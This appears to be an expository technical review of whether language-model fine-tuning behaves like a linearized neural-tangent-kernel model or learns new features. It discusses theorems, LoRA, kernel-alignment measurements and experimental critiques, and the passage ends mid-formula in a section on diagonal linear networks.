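# Whether language model fine-tuning is lazy (near-linear) or learns new features

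## The two training regimes and what they mean for a pretrained model

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible next words, or pieces of words, in a text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are adjustable numbers. Large models have billions of them. In pretraining, the weights start out random and are adjusted until the network predicts a very large body of general text well. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and continues training on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as labelled film reviews or questions with good answers. Post-training is the broader term for whatever developers do to a model after pretraining. It usually includes fine-tuning on example conversations, and often reinforcement learning, which trains the model using scores given to its own answers.

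Fine-tuning could change a pretrained model in two ways. The model already computes many features, which are quantities derived from the input that are useful for prediction, such as whether a review sounds hostile. In the lazy regime, also called the kernel regime, fine-tuning keeps these features fixed and changes only how much each one counts towards the output. In the feature-learning regime, also called the rich regime, it changes the features themselves. The old and precise theory of linear models applies in the lazy regime, but training there can only recombine the features the model learned in pretraining.

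### The linearized model and its kernel

Let f(x; θ) be the model's output on input x when its weights are θ. To keep the notation simple, let the output be a single number, for instance the score of "great" minus the score of "terrible" as the next word after a film review. Call the pretrained weights θ₀. For weights near θ₀, the first-order Taylor expansion gives

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

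The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) has one entry per weight, giving the rate at which the output on x would change if that weight rose slightly. The right-hand side is the linearized model. It is linear in the weights but not in the input, because the gradient depends on x in as complicated a way as the network does. The entries of the gradient act as the linearized model's features.

Now take one step of gradient descent on a single training example x₁. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is the product of two things: the output derivative χ, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, and ∇f(x₁). The output derivative is close to zero when the model already answers well. With learning rate η, the step moves the weights by −ηχ∇f(x₁), and the expansion then gives the change in the output on any other input x:

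change in f(x) ≈ −η χ K(x, x₁), where K(x, x₁) = ⟨∇f(x), ∇f(x₁)⟩.

The inner product K is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. It measures how strongly training on one input changes the output on another. When computed on an actual finite network, it is called the empirical NTK, and in work on fine-tuning the gradients are usually evaluated at the pretrained weights.

Kernel regression predicts the value at a new point as a weighted sum of its similarities to the training points, with coefficients chosen to fit the labels. Training a linearized model by gradient descent amounts to the same thing. Each step adds multiples of the training examples' gradients to the model's weights, and those gradients never change, so after any number of steps θ − θ₀ is a sum Σ cᵢ∇f(xᵢ). Substituting this into the expansion gives the output f(x; θ₀) + Σ cᵢK(x, xᵢ). With squared loss, training to convergence yields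 the coefficients that solve a linear system whose right-hand side is the labels minus the pretrained model's outputs, so kernel regression fits the error in those outputs. With the cross-entropy loss used for language models, the coefficients have no such closed-form solution, but the output is still a weighted sum of the same form. Adam, the most common optimizer for language models, rescales the gradient separately for each weight, which requires a different kernel.

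### From infinite width to pretrained networks

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced the kernel to study networks with random starting weights. They proved that as the hidden layers of such a network grow infinitely wide, the kernel converges to a fixed formula and stays constant throughout training. As the number of neurons grows, the change in each one shrinks toward zero, but together the changes still shift the output. For squared loss, the training error along each principal component of the kernel then shrinks exponentially at a rate equal to that component's eigenvalue. On a batch of 512 handwritten digits, the three largest eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078, so the second component takes about forty times as long to learn as the first.

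In real networks, which have finite width, the kernel changes during training. Jacot and colleagues trained networks of width 500 and 10,000 for 200 steps and found that the kernel tended to "inflate", visibly in the narrower network and hardly at all in the wider one. They also noted that multiplying the kernel by a constant has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by that constant.

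Width turned out not to be essential. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, gave lazy training its name and showed that almost any model becomes lazy if one multiplies its output by a large enough factor, provided the output starts near zero. A tiny movement of the weights then suffices to fit the labels, and over so short a distance the gradients barely change. For squared loss they derived a sufficient condition for laziness. The quantity

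κ = (distance from output to target) × (size of the second derivative) ÷ (size of the first derivative)²

must be much smaller than one.

They doubted that laziness explains why neural networks work. On the image benchmark CIFAR-10, a widened VGG-11 network reached 89.7% test accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7% in the lazy regime. For a widened ResNet, the figures were 91.0% and 56.7%. An earlier method that used random features, with no feature learning, had reached 84.2%. But these networks started from random weights, so their initial gradients reflected nothing learned from images. The results are therefore weak evidence about a network already trained on a million images.

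Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, took the kernel to that second case. They started with ResNets pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection, attached a fresh random output layer, and computed the empirical NTK at those weights. They then compared kernel regression with ordinary fine-tuning and with a linear model on the last layer's activations alone. The test error rates were:

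| Network | Dataset | Last layer only | Empirical NTK | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 14.0% | 6.7% | 4.3% |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 33.9% | 19.0% | 15.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Flowers-102 | 9.7% | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| ResNet-101 | Food-101 | 33.7% | 21.3% | 15.3% |

The kernel closes between two thirds and five sixths of the gap between the last layer and full fine-tuning. The remaining gap, six points on Food-101, is not a clean measure of feature learning, because Wei and colleagues approximated the kernel using a single output and because regression uses a different loss from ordinary training.

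Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the approach to text. They asked, among other things, why tuning a hundred million weights on a couple of dozen examples does not lead to overfitting. Standard fine-tuning puts a new classifier on top of the model. Prompt-based fine-tuning instead phrases the task as word prediction, with the model filling a blank after a review with "great" or "terrible", so it needs no new output layer. They define kernel behaviour by two properties. Linearization requires that a first-order expansion predict the change in outputs well, and fixed features requires that the output gradients stay close to their pretrained values. They define linearization one step at a time, using the gradient at the current weights, so any sufficiently small step satisfies it. Whether fine-tuning counts as kernel behaviour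 therefore depends mostly on the fixed-features property.

*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a penalty that keeps fine-tuning close to its linear approximation. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the kernel of a pretrained transformer stays stable when the network is wide enough. Whether a given run meets such conditions depends on the task and the prompt as well as width.

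### Can a model with a fixed kernel transfer anything?

A well-known objection is that the NTK is the wrong tool for studying fine-tuning. The forum post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* argues that in the infinite-width limit, the functions that individual neurons compute do not change during training, so anything like a car detector would have to exist in the random starting network, which is very unlikely. Pretraining therefore leaves the kernel unchanged and gives fine-tuning no new features to build on. The post draws on *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020), which shows that pretraining in this limit transfers no better than random initialization, even when fine-tuning updates the whole network.

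A commenter objected that pretraining still changes the starting outputs, which can influence the solution training reaches. The post's author agreed but thought this was a very weak kind of transfer. For example, if eyes correlate with the answer in the first task, it helps only if they correlate in the same direction in the new task, and it does harm if the direction is reversed.

This argument seems right for networks that are lazy from random weights onward. Near-linear fine-tuning is a different hypothesis because it places no limit on how much pretraining changes features. The kernel comes from the gradients of the pretrained network, and if that network contains a car detector, the gradients depend on it. Measurements by Wei and colleagues support this. They estimated how fast the error of kernel regression falls as a power of the training set's size. For ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, the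 exponent was 0.014 with the kernel of a random network and 0.124 with the kernel after pretraining. The pretrained kernel did better because the functions needed to fit the labels lay more along its leading components, not because it was simpler. Its eigenvalues decayed more slowly than those of the random network's kernel.

The objection does keep some force. If a task needs a feature that the pretrained gradients cannot express, near-linear fine-tuning will not create it.

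Others dispute the objection even for infinite width. Sernau (2024), in *Infinite Width Models That Work*, argues that an infinite list of frozen features already contains whatever a finite network would learn, so training only has to select from it. In his experiments, infinite-width models performed worse than finite ones even when he disabled feature learning in the finite models. A new infinite-width limit based on Adam-like updates removed the gap. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) proposes a definition under which features evolve in the lazy regime too. Part of the dispute is over the word "feature", which can mean the activation of a hidden neuron or an entry of the output gradient. The lazy regime as defined above concerns the gradients.

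### A model with two weights

The smallest model that shows both regimes is f(x) = abx, with two trainable weights a and b. Its gradient is (bx, ax), so the kernel between inputs x and x′ is (a² + b²)xx′. At x = 1 the output is ab and the kernel is a² + b². If the weights start equal, gradient descent keeps them equal, so the kernel is always twice the output.

Suppose training has to raise the output at x = 1 by one. If the output starts at 100, training moves it to 101 and the kernel from 200 to 202, a change of 1%. If the output starts at 0.01, training moves it to 1.01 and the kernel from 0.02 to 2.02, about a hundredfold increase. The model is lazy in the first case and far from lazy in the second, although the architecture and the size of the correction are the same. The criterion of Chizat and colleagues, κ, correctly separates the two cases. The second derivative has size one throughout,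 so κ is 1/200 when the output starts at 100 and 1/0.02, or 50, when it starts at 0.01.

Learning speed changes along with the kernel. From the small start, the output at first responds to a given error about a hundred times more slowly than it does at the end, so it changes slowly for a long time and then rises quickly. People describe this kind of curve as a stagewise transition. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) builds its theory on networks made of many such products, one of the few solvable settings in which initial weight scale shifts a model between regimes.

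LoRA (low-rank adaptation) also uses a product of trainable factors. Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced this widely used fine-tuning method, which trains relatively few weights, in *LoRA* (2021). Full fine-tuning can change every entry of a pretrained weight matrix W₀, which has d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes W₀ and replaces it with W₀ + BA, where B is d by r, A is r by k, and the rank r is far smaller than d or k. Only A and B are trained. A starts random and B starts at zero, so the adapted model is initially identical to the pretrained one. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, applying LoRA with rank four to two kinds of attention matrix reduced the file needed for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The low rank restricts the form of the weight change but not its size, so LoRA's definition does not imply lazy training.

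### Four claims under one name

Papers call fine-tuning lazy, linear or kernel-like based on four different findings: the weights moved little, the linearized model predicted the outputs, the kernel stayed fixed, or the kernel changed in size but kept its direction. The two-weight model shows that some of these can hold when others do not.

| Claim | Output from 100 to 101 | Output from 0.01 to 1.01 |
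|---|---|---|
| Weights move little | each from 10 to 10.05 | each from 0.1 to 1.005 |
| Linearized model predicts the change of 1 | predicts 0.998 | predicts 0.181 |
| Kernel stays fixed | 200 to 202 | 0.02 to 2.02 |
| Kernel keeps its direction | exactly | exactly |

Two of the claims are equivalent when they hold exactly. *On the linearity of large non-linear models* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) shows that a model's kernel is the same at all weights if and only if the model is linear in its weights. Both claims hold approximately when the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights, is small over the distance the weights travel. If its norm stays below ε within a distance R of the starting weights, the kernel changes by an amount of order εR, and by Taylor's theorem the linearized model errs by at most εR²/2.

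If the kernel stays constant along the training path for both training and test inputs, the outputs follow the same equation as those of a linearized model in training, so the linear predictions will be good. But an experiment covers only one path and a limited set of inputs, so good predictions there don't prove that the kernel is fixed. Agreement on the training set is almost no evidence of a fixed kernel, since any two models that fit the labels agree there. Agreement on new inputs is better evidence, and matching outputs are stronger evidence than matching accuracy, because two models can choose the same answer with very different scores.

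Small weight movement alone implies none of the other claims, except in the trivial case of no movement. When the output of the two-weight model rises from 0.0001 to 0.0101, each weight moves by only 0.09, but the kernel grows a hundredfold. Liu and colleagues give a more general counterexample. They take a very wide network whose kernel is nearly constant and pass its output through a nonlinear function. With the same starting weights and the same weight changes, the new network's kernel changes substantially. They also warn that whether movement is "small" depends on how it is measured. In a wide network with m hidden neurons, each weight changes by an amount of order 1/√m, which vanishes as m grows, but the total Euclidean distance the weights move does not shrink. Laziness also doesn't require small movement, because a model that is linear in its weights stays linear however far they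 move.

A fixed kernel keeps its direction, but a kernel can also keep its direction while changing size, as the last row of the table shows. The usual measure of direction is kernel alignment, the cosine similarity between two kernel matrices, which ignores overall size. The direction cannot change in a model with one product, but it can in a model with two, one for each of two input coordinates. If both products start at 0.01 and training raises only the first to 1.01, the alignment between the old and new kernels, measured on one unit input per coordinate, falls to 0.71. If both started at 100, the same increase in the first would leave the alignment above 0.9999.

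Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, formally define what it means for the kernel's direction to stay nearly fixed. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with LoRA on financial sentiment and found that the kernel was not strictly constant, but its cosine with the initial kernel stayed above 0.99. They call a run "NTK-like" if this cosine never drops below 1 − ε. They prove that such a run follows the training dynamics of the initial kernel, with time rescaled to pass faster when the kernel has grown, plus a perturbation. The perturbation is at most √(2ε)/(1 − ε) times the product of the norms of the initial kernel and the output derivative.

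That allowance is 14% at a cosine of 0.99 and a third at 0.95. Since the comparison is with the norm of the whole kernel, one dominant component can hide large changes in the rest. In the digit spectrum of Jacot and colleagues, 14% of the first eigenvalue is six times the second, so an alignment of 0.99 would be compatible with a complete change in every component after the first. Their first component was almost a constant function, which does nothing to tell digits apart. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) reports alignments above 0.95 for LLaMA 3-8B after fine-tuning on yes-or-no questions. It uses the kernel as a guide for designing training methods, without claiming exact laziness.

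## Theory: when fine-tuning from a pretrained point stays close to linear

The criterion κ of Chizat and colleagues suggests two ways one might prove that fine-tuning is near-linear. One is to show that the model starts with small errors, and the other is to show that its weights stay in a region where the gradients hardly change. Malladi and colleagues take the first approach by assuming that the task is so close to pretraining that the model can almost do it already. Two other papers take the second approach. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* uses the width of the network to show that the weights move little, and *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* adds a penalty to keep them from moving far.

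### Tasks that resemble pretraining

In the film review task, let f be the score of the right word minus the score of the wrong one. The model gives the right word probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), and the cross-entropy loss is −ln p. The derivative of the loss with respect to f is the output derivative, χ = −(1 − p). Its size is the probability the model gives the wrong word, which is 0.05 when p = 0.95 and 0.5 when p = 0.5.

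Malladi and colleagues call a task natural if the output derivative on every example tends to zero as the pretrained model gets wider. They assume that an infinitely wide model, given a good prompt, would fill every blank in the task correctly, because their models learned to fill in blanks during pretraining. They prove that prompt-based fine-tuning on a natural task has both the linearization property and the fixed-features property in the infinite-width limit. The theorem requires that the network's outputs stay bounded as width grows, that training can change them, and that the network can be expressed as a Tensor Program, a formalism for computing infinite-width limits that covers transformers.

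They illustrate the mechanism with a three-layer linear network, f(x) = VᵀWUx, in which V is frozen. One gradient step on an example x₁ changes U by an amount proportional to χWᵀV and W by an amount proportional to χV(Ux₁)ᵀ. Multiplying out the new output gives the old output plus three terms. Two contain one weight change each, so they are proportional to χ, and their sum equals the kernel's prediction. The third contains both weight changes and is proportional to χ². During pretraining χ is of order one, so all three terms are of similar size and the linear approximation fails. In fine-tuning on a natural task χ tends to zero, so the χ² term becomes negligible next to the other two.

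The features stay nearly fixed for the same reason. The gradient with respect to W is V(Ux)ᵀ, so it changes only if U changes. Pretraining changes U by order one, but fine-tuning changes it only by order χ.

In the two-weight model f(x) = abx, for example, one gradient step at x = 1 changes the output from ab to ab − ηχ(a² + b²) + η²χ²ab, where η is the learning rate and χ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. If the weights are equal, the nonlinear part of the change (the last term) is ηχ/2 times the size of the linear part (the middle term). With a learning rate of 0.4, that is 10% when χ is 0.5 and 1% when χ is 0.05.

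For more than one step, the proof must show that χ stays small. Each step changes the outputs by order χ, and the slope of the loss can change only at a bounded rate, so χ keeps its original order after any fixed number of steps. Under plain gradient descent, the size of a step depends only on the product of the learning rate and χ, so a small χ acts like a reduced learning rate. Existing infinite-width theory shows that reducing the learning rate enough puts a network in the kernel regime.

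A randomly initialized head violates the condition. Its initial scores are unrelated to the labels, however good the pretrained network is. With two classes, the output derivative starts at about 0.5, and widening the network does not lower it. These large derivatives then drive updates to the pretrained layers too. One remedy is to train the head alone first. Malladi and colleagues did this in their standard fine-tuning runs, so those runs do not test a random head.

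The assumption of a natural task can be checked against the average output derivative, measured on nine two-class tasks for RoBERTa-base (width 768) and RoBERTa-large (width 1,024). The values ranged from 0.25 to 0.56. From the smaller model to the larger one, they fell on four tasks, rose on three and stayed the same on two. These results show no steady fall toward zero, although the larger model is also deeper, which makes the effect of width harder to isolate. The size of the derivative is also a poor predictor of which tasks show kernel behaviour. The opinion task MPQA, at 0.38 for the smaller model, consistently failed the tests of kernel behaviour, while the paraphrase task MRPC, at 0.56, did not consistently fail them.

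The definition is also strict because it applies to every example. If a confident model gives "great" a probability of 0.95 and the label is wrongly "terrible", the output derivative on that review is 0.95. With cross-entropy and labels that are simply right or wrong, the derivative reaches zero only if f grows without limit, but the theorem requires bounded outputs. Squared loss can satisfy both conditions. For cross-entropy, the theorem is better read as describing what happens when the errors are small than as a claim about a limit that can be reached.

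The most important restriction is that the proof holds the number of steps fixed as the width grows. Over those steps, the outputs change by an amount of order χ, which tends to zero. So the theorem describes a model that gets almost everything right before fine-tuning and whose outputs then change very little.

### A kernel for early training with Adam

Adam needs its own kernel because it rescales gradients. It divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Early in training with a small learning rate, each weight's gradient is nearly the same from step to step, so this ratio is close to +1 or −1. Adam then behaves like SignGD, which moves every weight by the same amount η, opposite to the sign of its gradient. Malladi and colleagues found that the two gave similar accuracy, for instance 77.4% with SignGD and 76.9% with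 Adam on the inference task SNLI with 64 examples per class.

For a single training example x₁ the gradient of the loss is χ∇f(x₁), and its sign is sign(χ) times sign(∇f(x₁)), entry by entry. Substituting this step into the first-order expansion, and using fixed features to replace current gradients with pretrained ones, gives

change in f(x) ≈ −η sign(χ) ⟨∇f(x), sign(∇f(x₁))⟩.

The inner product is the sign-based kernel, which, unlike the ordinary kernel, is not symmetric. Suppose the gradient is (3, −1) on one input and (1, 2) on another. The ordinary kernel between them is 1 in either direction. The sign-based kernel is 2 for the effect on the first input of training on the second, and −1 for the reverse. Training to raise the output on the second input therefore also raises it on the first, but training to raise it on the first lowers it on the second. Because asymmetric kernel regression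 is awkward to solve, they also used a symmetric version that takes the sign of both gradients, although the derivation yields the asymmetric one.

The formula contains the sign of χ but not its size, so an almost correct answer produces as large a step as a completely wrong one. To keep updates small when errors are small, the proof assumes that the fine-tuning learning rate is smaller than the pretraining rate in proportion to the largest output derivative. Malladi and colleagues note that practitioners do find lower learning rates best for fine-tuning. Still, small updates with Adam depend on this choice of learning rate, and nothing about the task guarantees them.

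The result also applies only to the early stage of training. Malladi and colleagues report that Littwin and Yang (2023) found that no kernel can describe general Adam training when the batch size is large. A difficulty appears even with a batch of two examples. If the output gradients for some weight are +1 on one example and −1 on the other, the sign of the combined gradient depends on which example has the larger output derivative. A slight change in either derivative can reverse the whole step for that weight, and different weights reverse at different points. The step is therefore not a sum of one fixed contribution per example, which a kernel formula requires it to be.

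### Stability from width

*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* drops the assumption that the output derivative vanishes and requires only that the pretrained model's average error on the new task stay bounded. The theorem covers networks built from transformer decoder blocks, with layer normalization and a finite number of attention heads but no positional encoding. The networks are trained by full-batch gradient descent on a regression task with squared error. They divide attention scores by the width n instead of the usual √n.

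The learning rate has to be η₀/n, with η₀ below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the infinite-width kernel matrix on the target data. The smallest eigenvalue must be positive. The width must exceed some threshold, for which the theorem gives no number. With high probability, the kernel matrix then never moves further from its pretrained value than

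6L³R₀ / (N²λ_min√n),

where N is the number of fine-tuning examples, R₀ bounds the initial error and L is a constant that does not depend on the width. The error of the linearized model shrinks at the same rate in n, apart from logarithmic factors. Quadrupling the width thus roughly halves both bounds.

Fine-tuning stays close to linear because the output gradient changes little relative to its size. In a network of width n, the gradient has a norm of order √n, so with a learning rate of order 1/n each step moves the weights by order 1/√n. The training error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step, so the total distance moved is also of order 1/√n. Over that distance the gradient changes by order one, ignoring logarithms, which is small compared with √n. The same argument applies to a pretrained network with a new random head, where the natural-task condition fails.

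The proof's weak point is its treatment of pretraining. To apply these estimates at the pretrained weights, it first shows that those weights lie within a distance of order 1/√n of the random initial weights. It does so by applying the same stability argument to pretraining, which means that the kernel hardly changes in pretraining either. Pretraining in this proof is therefore lazy too, and the objection that infinite-width pretraining gives fine-tuning no new features applies in full. Real pretraining is different, since Wei and colleagues found that it greatly improved the kernel of an image network, and Malladi and colleagues reject fixed gradients as a description of pretraining for large models.

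The framework uses kernel stability to explain why a few epochs of fine-tuning are usually enough. It divides the prediction error into bias, variance and a term for accumulated kernel change. The combined bound on bias and variance falls as training continues, up to a maximum time, while the bound on kernel change rises. An optimal stopping time balances the two bounds. Nobody can compute it in practice, and the experiments used held-out data to decide when to stop training.

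A second application is to task vectors, the differences between fine-tuned and pretrained weights. In a linearized model, adding the task vectors of two tasks adds their effects on the outputs. If each vector affects only the inputs of its own task, the combined model performs both tasks. In experiments with the language model GPT-Neo 1.3B, adding task vectors worked well even for pairs of tasks whose vectors were correlated. This agrees with near-linearity, but the theory had predicted success only for tasks whose kernel functions are orthogonal.

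The main experiment tested a prediction about sample size. If the kernel's k-th eigenvalue falls as k^(−2β), the prediction error should fall with the number of examples N at least as fast as N^(−2β/(2β + 1)), so tasks with a larger β should need less data. Using 100 examples from each dataset, the researchers estimated β at 0.60, 0.58 and 0.54 for three text-similarity tasks, and at 0.62, 0.55 and 0.51 for Amazon reviews, MRPC and the inference task RTE. Within each group, the model performed better on tasks with a larger β. A random ordering would match both groups one time in 36, but the uncertainty ranges for the first two similarity tasks overlap.

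However, the predicted differences are very small. The exponents are 0.55 for Amazon reviews and 0.50 for RTE, so ten times as much data should cut the error to 28% and 31% of its original value, respectively. In the experiment, the model came close to its best performance on Amazon reviews with fewer than 500 examples, while on RTE it improved most slowly and had its lowest accuracy. Eigenvalue decay can hardly explain such a large difference. The experiment also did not track the kernel during training, so it does not test the stability theorem itself.

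### A penalty for leaving the pretrained weights

*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* changes the training objective instead of making assumptions about the task or the width. It adds (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the squared error, so a larger λ penalizes moving away from the pretrained weights more strongly. Let E be the norm of the pretrained model's errors on the training set, L₁ a bound on the size of the output gradient, and L₂ a bound on how fast that gradient changes with the weights. Both bounds must hold within distance r of the pretrained weights.

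Theorem 2 limits the movement of the weights after training time t:

‖θ_t − θ₀‖ ≤ 2L₁E(1 − e^(−λt))/λ.

Without a penalty this limit grows in proportion to t. With one, it levels off at 2L₁E/λ. Theorem 3 limits the gap between the outputs of the fine-tuned model and those of a trained linearized model:

gap ≤ 2L₁²E(4L₂E/λ + 1) × (t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ).

Theorem 4 states when the bounds L₁ and L₂ are guaranteed to hold. If λ is at least λ₀ = 2L₁E/r, the weights never leave the region of radius r, and the gap is at most 2L₁E(2rL₂ + L₁)t at all times t. If λ is smaller, the guarantee lasts until t = (1/λ) ln(1/(1 − λ/λ₀)).

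The main bound, in Theorem 3, stays finite at both extremes of the penalty strength λ. It approaches 4L₁²L₂E²t² as λ approaches zero and 2L₁²Et as λ grows without limit. The second limit is not zero, even though the penalty then holds the model at its starting point, because the proof compares the penalized model with a linearized model trained without any penalty. The linearized model goes on to fit the data while the fine-tuned model stays where it is, so the gap between them measures how much the penalty has prevented the model from learning.

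Neither model's training error ever exceeds E, so their outputs on the training set never differ by more than 2E, which gives a ceiling for comparison with the bound. The following table gives the bound at t = 0.5 with L₁ and E set to one, so the ceiling is 2 and L₂ equals κ.

| Penalty λ | Bound when κ = 0.005 | Bound when κ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| approaching 0 | 0.005 | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 4.9 |
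| 1 | 0.22 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 2.4 |
| growing without limit | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When κ is small, training is already lazy by Chizat and colleagues' criterion, and the penalty only weakens the guarantee. The penalty helps when κ is large, but the bound is still above the ceiling at λ = 10, where the weights can move at most 0.2 under Theorem 2.

The guarantee also weakens as training continues. With a very strong penalty, the bound reaches the ceiling at t = 1/L₁². By then the linearized model has learned at most 86% of the fastest component of its kernel. With the eigenvalues that Jacot and colleagues measured on handwritten digits, it would have learned less than 5% of the second-fastest. Without a penalty, the bound reaches the ceiling at t = 1/(L₁²√(2κ)), which is ten times later if κ is 0.005.

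The training method in the experiments differs from the one in Theorems 3 and 4. In the experiments, the penalty applies only when pulling the weights back toward their starting values would not raise the training error. Theorem 1 shows that this selective penalty keeps the error from rising. But in an exactly linear model trained on squared error with very small steps, pulling the weights back always raises the error, so the selective penalty would never apply. The bounds on the gap avoid this problem by assuming that the penalty is always on.

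### The penalty in practice

The experiments used rank-8 LoRA on RoBERTa-base, with cross-entropy loss and AdamW, neither of which the theorems cover. The two tasks were judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) and classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2). For each penalty strength, the experimenters recorded the distance the weights had moved, the gap between the fine-tuned and linearized models' outputs, and the accuracy.

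| λ | CoLA: distance | CoLA: gap | CoLA: accuracy | SST-2: distance | SST-2: gap | SST-2: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6% | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 1.39 | 80.4% | 0.37 | 2.64 | 91.5% |
| 2 | 0.53 | 1.25 | 79.4% | 0.42 | 2.96 | 92.4% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.27 | 80.2% | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.32 | 80.2% | 0.70 | 3.33 | 93.0% |
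| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 80.2% | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |

The penalty reliably keeps the weights closer to their pretrained values, and up to λ = 10 it lowers accuracy only slightly. Its effect on linearity is weaker and less regular. On CoLA, the strongest penalty reduces the distance by 71% but the gap by only 28%, and the gap at λ = 5 is larger than at any weaker penalty except zero. On SST-2, the gap is largest at λ = 0.1. The weights move furthest with no penalty (2.52), but the gap there is 2.79, which is smaller than at λ = 2, where the weights move only 0.42. Distance from the pretrained weights is therefore a poor measure of how nonlinear a run has been. Each entry comes from a single point in training, so some of the irregularity may be noise.

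It is hard to judge from the gap alone whether any of these runs is near-linear, because the table does not include the total change that fine-tuning made to the outputs. The experimenters also measured how much the models' predictions differed, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. On SST-2 it was 0.54 without a penalty and 0.32 at λ = 50. If these are averages per review in natural-logarithm units, 0.54 corresponds to one model being 99% sure of an answer to which the other gives 55%, a substantial disagreement when one model is supposed to be a good approximation of the other.

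To support the smoothness assumption, an appendix reports that the model's Lipschitz constant, the greatest rate at which its output changes as the input varies, rose only from 0.0207 to 0.0211 as the weights moved away from their pretrained values. But L₁ and L₂ concern changes in the weights, not the input, so the assumption that the theorems need remains unmeasured.

The second half of *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* assumes near-linearity and uses the kernel to predict how well fine-tuning will work. The predictor, computed from 32 examples, is the kernel's condition number, which is the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue after adding a small constant to both. When LoRA adapted the attention keys in three layers, the condition numbers for CoLA, SST-2, Yelp reviews and IMDb reviews were 2,320, 451, 39 and 10. The accuracies were 73.3%, 83.6%,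 88.2% and 89.5%, rising as the condition number fell, as predicted. On Yelp, computing the kernel took 245 seconds, while fine-tuning took almost 13 hours.

The relation does not hold within a single task. On IMDb, the condition number ranged from 10 to 5,899 depending on which weights were trained, while accuracy stayed between 89.49% and 89.56%. The proposed explanation is that the small added constant should change with the number and kind of trained weights, but the experiments kept it fixed.

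The correlation observed across four tasks may be real, but the theory does not predict it either. Theorem 5 places the training error between a lower limit, which falls as the largest eigenvalue rises, and an upper limit, which depends on the smallest. In the experiments, the smallest eigenvalue was almost always close to zero, so the condition number depended mainly on the largest. A higher condition number therefore leaves the upper limit unchanged and reduces the lower one, which if anything allows a smaller error. Another bound, meant to guide the choice of layers, leaves the square root of an error ratio uncertain by at least a factor of the condition number in each direction, and the condition number was often in the thousands.

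### What sufficient conditions leave open

All of these theorems give sufficient conditions for near-linear training, so features may not change even when a condition fails. A model that is linear in its weights stays linear however wrong its initial outputs are, and a large pretrained model's gradients may be far more stable than the worst case covered by a proof. The output derivatives of 0.25 to 0.56 in RoBERTa therefore show that the natural-task theorem does not apply, but they are not evidence of feature learning.

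The theorems also do not cover the cases in which the question matters most. If developers want a model to give an answer to which it currently assigns a probability of 1%, the output derivative starts at 0.99, far from the limit that Malladi and colleagues analyse. The width argument allows an error this large, but only in a network whose pretraining was itself lazy. A penalty can hold the weights close enough to their pretrained values to keep the model nearly linear, but it may also prevent the model from learning the answer. Its inventors state that their analysis does not extend to ordinary fine-tuning without the penalty.

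## What makes fine-tuning change its features: solvable models and controlled tests

Whether fine-tuning leaves the lazy regime depends on at least three settings: the starting scale of the weights, the learning rate, and the size of the output head (the final layer, which turns the model's last activations into scores). The evidence on starting scale comes from a solvable model, image networks and a tiny transformer trained on arithmetic. Researchers have varied the learning rate and head size in real language models, but they mostly measured changes in hidden activations rather than in the kernel.

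### The scale of the starting weights

In the two-weight model, a correction that is lazy when the starting weights are large is far from lazy when they are small. Anguita and colleagues analyze how scale affects a larger network that is pretrained and then fine-tuned. They note that most earlier theory of transfer covers either the kernel regime or dense linear networks with one output. Dense linear networks transfer better when the two tasks need similar features, but lazy and rich training lead them to the same kind of solution, so they cannot be used to study what feature learning adds.

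The analysis uses a diagonal linear network, which multiplies each input coordinate by a coefficient β and adds up the results. Each coefficient is a difference of two products, β = w⁺v⁺ − w⁻v⁻, where the w's are hidden weights and the v's are output weights. Having two products lets the coefficient start at zero without the gradient vanishing. Two numbers describe the initialization before pretraining. The overall scale is c = w⁺w⁻ + v⁺v⁻. The relative scale, written s here, runs from −1, when all the weight is in the output layer, to 1, when it is all in the hidden layer.

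Pretraining fits a first task with infinitesimally small gradient steps. Before fine-tuning, Anguita and colleagues set both hidden weights of each coordinate to the sum w⁺ + w⁻ and both output weights to a constant, which is zero in the calculations below. The network's output is then zero again, but the hidden weights stay large for coordinates that pretraining used. The neural tangent kernel for a unit input on one coordinate therefore starts fine-tuning at

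K₀ = 2c(1 + s)(1 + √(1 + (β_pre/c)²)),

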